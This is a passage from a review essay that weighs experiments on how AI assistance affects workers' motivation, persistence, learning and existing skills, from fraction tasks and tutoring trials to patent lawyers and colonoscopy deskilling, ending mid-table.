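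These findings are compatible with the experiments, because most jobs still involve little AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for about 5% of working hours in the United States in early 2026. If people lose some interest for an hour after using AI, a survey about their job as a whole would probably miss it. The losses may also fade as people get used to switching, but a half-hour experiment is too short to test this.

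### Competent AI that takes the initiative

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, tested how people feel about an AI that speaks up without being asked, unlike the AI in these writing tasks. They showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which an assistant called TAI talked to the team lead. TAI was a loudspeaker in a decorated pot, playing lines the researchers had prepared. Its suggestions were either good or poor, and it either waited to be called on or kept joining in unasked. Twenty-five participants with supervisory jobs imagined being the team lead, and the other 25 imagined being team members.

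After each video, participants rated the team lead's job on a standard questionnaire, which yields a score for how motivating a job is likely to be:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

*Task identity* means doing a piece of work from start to finish, *task significance* is its effect on other people, and *feedback* is information about how well one is doing. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, so the score can range from 1 to 125. Participants who imagined being the team lead gave these average scores:

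| TAI's suggestions | TAI waits to be asked | TAI joins in unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 46 | 44 |
| Good | 50 | 22 |

The job scored as most motivating when a competent assistant waited to be asked, and least motivating when it joined in unasked. With good suggestions, the autonomy rating fell from 3.7 to 2.4 when TAI joined in unasked. That drop alone would cut the motivation score by about a third, because the formula multiplies by autonomy. Participants explained that TAI interrupted constantly and made the team lead redundant, whereas a lead who had to correct a poor assistant still seemed to be in charge.

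Self-determination theory can explain this pattern, since a helpful machine doesn't necessarily reduce autonomy if the person decides when to use it. Self-efficacy may also explain it, since participants in the lead role rated theirs at 5.8 out of 7 with the competent assistant that waited and 4.2 with the competent one that joined in.

Even with a quiet TAI, though, participants in the role of team members rated the lead's work lower when the TAI's suggestions were good (41) than when they were poor (48). One remarked that the lead seemed to have few ideas and had to consult TAI.

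But the participants were few, and they gave opinions about an imagined job instead of doing any work. The questionnaire measures whether a job looks motivating, not how motivated anyone is. The assistant that took the initiative was also rude and kept talking over the team lead. A human expert who did the same might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

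### Giving up on problems

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., April 2026) measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. Ratings of interest and meaning don't show whether people will stop trying. The paper's three experiments involved 1,222 Americans from an online research platform and used OpenAI's GPT-5.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had the AI in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so people had no reason to skip except to avoid the work. The other two experiments followed the same plan, but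 the last used reading comprehension questions like those on the SAT, a US college admission test.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved without AI (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Second, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Third, reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap in scores but a serious flaw. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Including a few people who failed an attention check, the study excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The group without AI therefore lost its weakest members, while the group with AI kept its own.

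The exclusions could account for the whole difference. If every excluded participant had scored zero on the last three problems, the full-group averages would have been about 55% with prior AI and 54% without. Zero is an extreme assumption, but people who could solve at most 2 of 12 problems would not have scored much higher. The gap in skipping would also disappear if the excluded participants had skipped about half of the last three problems.

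Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none. The exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it before the last three problems.

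The gap in scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still more than chance would be likely to produce (p = 0.019). The gap was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start. The difference in skipping was 3 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The largest of the three experiments, which also fixed the flaw in the first, is therefore good evidence that people did worse after using AI, but weak evidence that they gave up more.

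Skipped problems counted as wrong, so the two measures overlap. But skipping doesn't account for the whole gap in scores. Even if people had solved every problem they skipped, the solve rates would have been 81% and 84%.

The reading experiment provides better evidence on persistence. The gap in skip rates was 7 percentage points (p = 0.008), but it is based on a small number of skips. Each person had three questions, so the group with prior AI skipped roughly 20 in total and the other group two or three. Some of these skips were quick guesses, because the researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip. When they excluded the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%. The difference remained significant, but a few people could account for much of it.

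After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had access to the AI how they had used it. About 61% said they had used it mainly for answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it.

| Use of the AI | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 89% | 7% |
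| Never had it | 77% | 7% |

Like the Othello players, these people chose how to use the AI, so their results can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Anyone in a hurry, for example, may both ask for answers and skip problems. The differences between people who make different choices can be large. Those who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than people who never had it. They couldn't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so people who were better at fractions or more determined must have been more likely to ignore it.

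Liu and colleagues point out that these groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But three easy problems are only a rough measure of skill, and they hardly measure determination. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives only hints or one that gives answers.

### Explanations for the lower scores and extra skipping

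Lack of practice probably explains part of the drop in scores. People without AI worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems before the test and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied answers did little of this work. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one in the practice phase, which gave a clear advantage to people who had worked it out by hand. Lack of practice can also increase skipping, because people are less inclined to try a problem they aren't sure how to solve. Skipping is therefore not independent of ability, contrary to what Liu and colleagues assume.

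Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment. Five multiple-choice practice questions will hardly improve an adult's reading, although they may teach the format. Several practice questions, like the test questions, asked how the author of one text would respond to another.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so ordinary work feels like more effort than before. This would also help explain why Wu and colleagues' participants were bored and why people who had copied text were dissatisfied with their own writing. If this is the cause, the effect should fade as people readjust, but three problems given right after the AI is removed are too few to show whether it does. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do, which fits the lower self-efficacy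 after copying.

Some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing ChatGPT. The instructions mentioned that it would not be available for some problems, but it disappeared without further warning. The groups without AI in the second and third experiments also lost a sidebar, but it held only familiar solutions or general advice about reading, which few people would resent losing. A fairer comparison would take a calculator away from another group. If those people skipped just as often, the cause would be losing a useful tool, whether or not it was AI.

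The instructions may have contributed too. Liu and colleagues told people without AI to take their time in both the second experiment and the reading experiment, and in the second they also encouraged them to use pen and paper. They gave the AI groups no such advice. Ten minutes of working with pen and paper is better preparation for a three-step fraction than typing into a chat window.

Low stakes alone cannot explain the differences, because they were the same for both groups. But people lose little by skipping when the stakes are low, so even slight reluctance can show up in the results. They might push through it if a grade or a customer depended on the work, although METR's programmers held back real tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

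The Othello players in Li and colleagues' experiment also lost their assistant, but afterwards they played about as well as people who had never had it. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per game than the group without AI. Annoyance is therefore less likely to be a general explanation for the lower scores, since the Othello players had as much reason to be annoyed. These players may have had more practice than Liu and colleagues' participants, because they had to send at least five messages to an assistant set up as a coach. But Li and colleagues measured how well people played, not whether they gave up, so their results cannot settle why people skipped more problems.

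## Learning a new skill with AI help

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments who copied answers from an AI got little practice at fractions. Losing practice matters most for people who are still learning, so AI help may harm students and newcomers to a job more than experts. It may also benefit them more, because few could afford a private tutor and a chatbot can explain the same point repeatedly. Trials of learning with AI have found both harms and benefits.

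### Why effort helps people learn

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what remains after a delay and under new conditions. One can improve while the other gets worse. Students who reread a chapter may do well on a quiz a few minutes later, but those who close the book and try to recall it usually remember more after a week. This kind of recall is one of the "desirable difficulties" described earlier, a term used by the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork.

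Recalling a fact or a method makes it easier to recall next time, and failing to recall it shows the learner what to study. Learners also benefit from correcting their own errors. Suppose a student adds 2/3 and 1/4 by adding the tops and bottoms separately, and gets 3/7. If the student notices that 3/7 is smaller than 2/3 and works out what went wrong, the lesson applies to every sum of fractions. If an AI supplies the answer, 11/12, the student learns only the answer to that sum.

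Some difficulties do little to help beginners learn, such as being stuck on an error message for an hour. An AI that explains the message gives them more time for useful practice. Feedback can also be too vague to use. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) varied the AI feedback that 329 students received. Students who got only prompts to reflect often did nothing with them. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback, and a mix of the two worked best.

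AI can also comment on an attempt while leaving all the practice to the learner. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

Older technologies have reduced or increased the practice learners get. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, gives the example of robotic surgery, which let the expert surgeon control the whole procedure from a console. Trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Chess players who trained with computers, by contrast, gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves.

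### Trials that found harm

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Some students used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, and others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions.

According to Fan, students with the ordinary AI chat did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students with the AI tutor did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students without AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 50 points on the exam, students with the ordinary chat would have averaged 41.5.

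This is good evidence that whether the same model harms learning can depend on how a school sets it up. It is weaker evidence that hints help, because the tutor group's large lead in practice disappeared in the exam. The tutor may have prevented the harm without teaching students more than ordinary practice did.

Adults learning at work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for a task to finish. Engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and engineers without one averaged 67%. The AI group understood the concepts less well and was worse at reading and debugging code. It also did not finish significantly faster on average, so these engineers learned less without saving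 much time. The gap in quiz scores is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 52 people the true effect could be much smaller.

Barcaui (2025) waited longest before testing, giving 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Fan reports that those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. Because the test was a surprise, students couldn't make up the difference by revising for it. Most trials test people within minutes or days and may miss differences in how fast they forget.

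### Trials that found gains

In many trials, learners choose how long to study. Those who finish sooner with AI may learn less because they study less, even if they learn as much per minute. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) set out to measure how much students learn in a fixed time.

In the spring of 2025, researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students to computer labs that either allowed or banned AI. Students in the AI labs had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and about 70% of them used AI. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. The students then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and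 wrote another essay, also without AI. The researchers had not told them that the second session would include more tests.

On the immediate test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right, and access to AI still raised scores by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which would move an average student above about 58% of their classmates. The gain on each test was roughly 0.4 of a question per student. Access to AI also improved essays written in the second session by 0.24 standard deviations.

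Each result has a different weakness. Students in the AI labs were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the statistical evidence for gains in that session is a little weaker (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay). Together, the results make a modest benefit likely and serious harm in this setting unlikely.

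The students with AI rated their enjoyment of the task 11% higher, though this difference is also uncertain (p = 0.063). They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. AI took over part of the work, but students used the time it saved to study the same topic. They knew that a test was coming and that each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. They also had little else to do, since they had to stay in the lab for at least 50 minutes. Students doing homework in their free time might use AI to finish early instead.

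Differences between the tests may also help explain why these students gained and Bastani's did not. Contractor and Reyes tested whether students knew facts and understood mechanisms, which people can learn from a good explanation. A mathematics exam tests whether students can carry out a method, which few people learn without trying it themselves. But the students' essays a week later also improved, and those required analysis and argument.

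Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other experimental studies and found an average effect of +0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of the trials tested tools adapted for teaching, so the average does not show that ordinary chatbots help. It may also be too high. Fan cites an analysis of mathematics education studies that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that disappointing results were less likely to be published.

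Some workers keep part of what they gain from AI when they work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that introduced a generative AI assistant. Productivity rose most among new and less skilled agents. Yao reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

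One explanation is that the agents learned from the AI's suggestions. A suggestion about a real customer's problem can work like a solved example in a textbook, especially if the agent soon meets the same problem again. But support agents also get faster with experience, so researchers who compare agents with their earlier speed have to separate the effect of experience from that of the suggestions, and faster chats are only one sign of skill.

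Law students have shown a similar benefit. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which students used AI to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Those who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it. Students who start with a clearer understanding of the material may get more out of the unaided work that follows.

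### Consultants and patent lawyers

AI can also improve people's work without changing what they can do by themselves. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report an experiment with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never written code. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone. A randomly chosen group got GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others got 20 minutes of training in resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

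The consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on the coding task, 20 points higher on the statistics task and 17 points higher on the prediction task. GPT-4 users who already knew some coding matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics. Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the group that hadn't.

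Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. The consultants who used AI did much better work than colleagues who spent the same time with ordinary resources, and afterward they answered the technical questions about as well. That may be enough for a firm that needs the analysis once and can rely on having the AI. But it would be a mistake to assign these consultants to check data science based on the scores they earned with AI.

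One trial tested patent lawyers after some had used AI for months. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers randomly gave 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms an AI writing tool, and the other 43 worked without one. The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite passages, give feedback and look for inconsistencies, according to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Gemini 2.5 Pro became its default chat model during the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026.

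The lawyers drafted a patent for a fictional product after about 10 days and another after about 90 days. Lawyers from a different firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to AI raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations in the first draft and 0.38 in the second, and lawyers with under seven years' experience gained the most.

The researchers then tested everyone without AI by giving them a flawed patent to correct. Its errors included unnecessary uses of "must" or "essential", which can narrow what a patent protects. Lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations on average, but junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who had not, though more of them scored well and more scored badly.

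Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people with a foundation could build on it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). An experienced lawyer can compare an AI's draft with hundreds of others and notice what is clever or wrong, while a beginner has less to compare it with. The wider spread of junior scores could mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

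However, only 24 junior lawyers completed the unaided task, 17 who had used AI and 7 who had not. If scores varied about as much in both groups, the margin of error on the comparison between them would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The trial gives some evidence that senior lawyers improved, but with a margin that wide, the juniors could have gained or lost just as much.

The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, shows that Autor planned from the start to compare lawyers at different levels of expertise. Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the whole trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). About a third of each group dropped out, which makes it less likely that dropouts explain the result. However, the second draft and the correction task shared a four-hour limit, so if AI sped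 up drafting, lawyers who had it would have had more time for the corrections. Google also made the tool, paid for the trial and is a client of all 11 firms.

| Study | People and design | Model or tool | Unaided test | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students, randomised | GPT-4, ordinary chat | Exam after practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | GPT-4, hints only | Exam after practice | No detectable difference |
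| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers, randomised | Coding assistant | Quiz after the task | 50% against 67% |
| Barcaui | 120 students, randomised | Unrestricted chatbot | 45 days later | 11 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, randomised | GPT-4o | At once; a week later | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents, field study | Support assistant | During outages | Faster than before they had AI |
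| Wiles and colleagues | 573 consultants, randomised | GPT-4 | After the tasks | No detectable difference |
| Autor and colleagues | 133 patent lawyers, randomised | InFlow | After about three months | Seniors +0.45 SD; juniors unclear |

### Delegation and tutoring

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that they depend on how people use the AI. In delegation use, the AI produces the answer, while in tutoring use it explains, gives hints or comments on the person's own attempt.

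Contractor and Reyes use an economic model to compare an AI tutor with an AI that writes a student's essay. In the model, the student divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, and the essay improves when the student writes more carefully or knows more. With an AI tutor, each minute of research yields more knowledge, so the student does more research. When an AI writes the essay, neither the student's writing nor their knowledge affects its quality, so the student puts less effort into both writing and research.

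In this model, a student delegates when the AI's essay is good enough compared with the one they would write themselves. Students who value knowledge for its own sake require a better AI essay before they delegate. The leading models of late 2026 write better essays than GPT-4o did, so students might now delegate more often than the Middlebury students did.

To test the explanation, Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sort them by type of use. The table gives each group's difference from students without AI, in standard deviations:

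| Type of use | Share of AI users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Delegation | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who delegated the writing to AI handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their lead was gone. This fits the explanation well, but the group probably had only about six students, and its lower score on the later test could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Students who both delegated writing to AI and used it as a tutor did at least as well on the tests as those who used it only as a tutor. Having AI write some of the text evidently doesn't have to prevent learning if the student also asks for explanations.

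Other studies also suggest that how much people learn depends on how they use AI. Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned the library if they asked the AI to explain things, but scored far lower if they had it write or debug the code. In a study by Franco and colleagues (2026), students who copied and pasted a lot scored below students without AI. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that among Chinese secondary students who used AI, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students.

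In all these comparisons, as in the Othello and fraction experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations might have scored higher even without it. Experiments that randomly assign the type of help avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners away from delegation while everyone used the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them:

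- Bastani and colleagues' tutor raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chat.
- Gallegos (2026) gave students written guidance on using the AI, which raised scores by 0.22.
- Hou and colleagues (2026) had learners follow a structured sequence of prompts, which raised scores by 0.78.
- Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) required students to take notes as well as use the AI, which raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14.

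In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference to learning. Bassner and colleagues (2026) found that students learned about as much with a specially designed tutor as with ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance, and the students pasted fewer questions into the AI but did no better in the exam.

Franco's experiment is the most informative about self-selection because it includes both correlational and experimental evidence. Students who copied and pasted heavily did badly, but guidance that reduced pasting did not raise scores. Copying may therefore have been partly a sign that a student was struggling or uninterested. The guidance may also have changed students' habits too little to affect exam scores, or students may have typed their questions instead of pasting them.

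Letting learners choose when to get help can also make it less useful. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which chess students trained with an AI that gave tips at key moments. Those who could also ask for help whenever they wanted learned less. They could tell that the extra help was bad for their learning but used it anyway. Contractor and Reyes note that the training lasted 12 weeks, so the effect was not limited to a single session.

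Most of these experiments suggest that the type of help matters, and they are better evidence than comparisons between people who chose for themselves how to use AI. They don't establish why it matters. Hints might help because students think more, but a tutor that withholds answers may also keep students working longer or give them clearer explanations.

### People who choose to ask for help

Researchers can change how often people ask for help by changing the penalty for asking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment in which 124 people used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and finally alone again. Each time someone asked for help, a simulated AI revealed the correct position of one object. People earned one point for each puzzle they solved. For each request,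 some people lost 0.1 points and others lost 0.18.

The price was random, so differences between these groups show the effect of making help cheaper:

| Access to help | People | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | – | 1.95 |
| At 0.18 points | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| At 0.1 points | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People improved less when help was cheaper, which fits the idea that the help replaced practice. But the difference between cheap help and no help was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). In the final round, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

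All three groups improved on average, so even the group with cheap help shows no sign of a lost skill.

The researchers also compared people by whether they had asked for help. In the final round, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did. People who do not need help are less likely to ask for it, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that asking for help hurt performance.

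In a statistical model that accounted for initial ability, people gained more if they spent a larger share of their time working before they first asked for help. The number of requests made no difference once the model included this share. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes and then asks for three positions might therefore learn more than someone who immediately asks for one. But the researchers did not assign anyone to struggle first, and people who persisted may have been more interested in the puzzles. The measure also gives the maximum score to everyone who never asked for help, including those who couldn't.

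Self-selection is an even bigger problem in records of ordinary practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The website does not record whether someone has an AI's help, so Yao looked for likely signs of AI use. Someone who submits code from an AI should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick fixes after an error.

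After ChatGPT's release, users whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Ratings come from contests and measure skill relative to other users. This pattern held for ordinary users, but not clearly for those who had also qualified for one of two elite competitions, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person. In one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), students compete in teams. Among ICPC contestants who had started on Codeforces after AI tools became available, those whose practice had shifted further towards the traces tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055).

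Yao suggests that among people whose records show quick, clean solutions, ordinary users mostly let AI replace their practice, while elite contestants mostly used it to support theirs. Contestants who had learned nothing would have failed to qualify. If Yao is right, such a record can come from someone who is learning fast or from someone who is hardly learning at all.

A programmer who thinks carefully before submitting, or who sticks to easy problems, would leave the same traces in the records without using AI. The careful programmer might do well at the ICPC, and the one who avoids hard problems might improve slowly. The shift towards these traces also did not coincide closely with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, though one would expect it to if AI had caused the shift. The records cover years of practice by people with a stake in getting better,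 which no trial does, but researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who do not.

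## Loss of skills that workers already had

Workers can also lose skills they already had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. This matters most when employers still count on the old skill, for example during a software outage.

Skills fade when people stop using them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes declarative knowledge, such as knowing the rules for writing off a machine in a company's accounts, from procedural knowledge, such as being able to do the write-off. People can lose either kind. As they rely more on software, they pay less attention to what it does, check its results less and stop keeping their knowledge up to date. Their skill then declines, which makes them need the software more.

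Trying less hard can look like a loss of skill. Suppose a doctor works with AI on Mondays but not on Tuesdays, and starts to miss more growths on Tuesdays. The doctor may have become worse at recognising growths, or may only be searching less carefully, out of a habit picked up on Mondays. A warning that someone will check Tuesday's work should fix a careless search almost at once, but a doctor who has forgotten what to look for needs practice.

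### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel. But the rate also depends on how many of the doctor's patients have adenomas.

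*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In November and December 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

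| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval: 1.6 to 10.5). If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, about 6 in every 100 patients in the later period had adenomas that the same doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

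Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, after (0.063 per colonoscopy) as before (0.062). But these were so rare that the margin of error was about half the rate, so doctors could have missed many more of them afterward without the study detecting it.

### Explanations for the Polish result

Chance alone would produce a difference this large across all 19 doctors less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0089). It could affect one doctor's results much more, because the doctors averaged only about 42 colonoscopies each in the earlier period. A doctor told The Hospitalist that their own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset, which is plausible for one person.

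The drop was uneven, though. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at Centre 3, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at Centre 2. Without Centre 3, the overall drop would be 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the large drops at centres with high initial rates could be regression to the mean, because a rate that is high partly through luck will probably be lower next time. This could explain why the rate fell more at some centres than at others, but not why it fell at all four.

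A change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

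Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the near-doubling in procedures could have tired or hurried the doctors. This explanation is less convincing because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the extra ones replaced screening. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less, though nobody reported it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

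The detection rate on days with AI is weak evidence that either the patients or the doctors' thoroughness changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients and the doctors' thoroughness had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been well above the earlier 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Either fewer adenomas among the new patients or less thorough inspection would explain this, because AI can only mark growths that the camera shows. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

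Forgetting is the least likely explanation, because the doctors kept practising without AI. They did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without it in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Osmani doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors using AI might put less effort into scanning for growths and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel.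 That could be a good use of attention with AI on, but doctors who kept the same habit without it would miss growths. Over several years, they could also lose the skill of scanning.

The explanations make different predictions about when a drop should begin and end:

| Explanation | When the drop begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Gradually, over months or years of little practice | Gradually, as people practise again |
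| Less attention | Soon after people start relying on AI | Soon after they know they must rely on themselves |
| Different patients or workload | When the patients or schedules change | When these change back, even if the AI stays |
| Chance | At no particular time | Probably in the next set of data |

The Polish study can't test these predictions well. It gives one average for the three months after the AI was introduced, and it ended while the doctors were still using AI on other days. The most likely causes of its result are a change in patients, a change in attention, or both.

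### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial did follow doctors after they lost access to AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to identify the type of growth.

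| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
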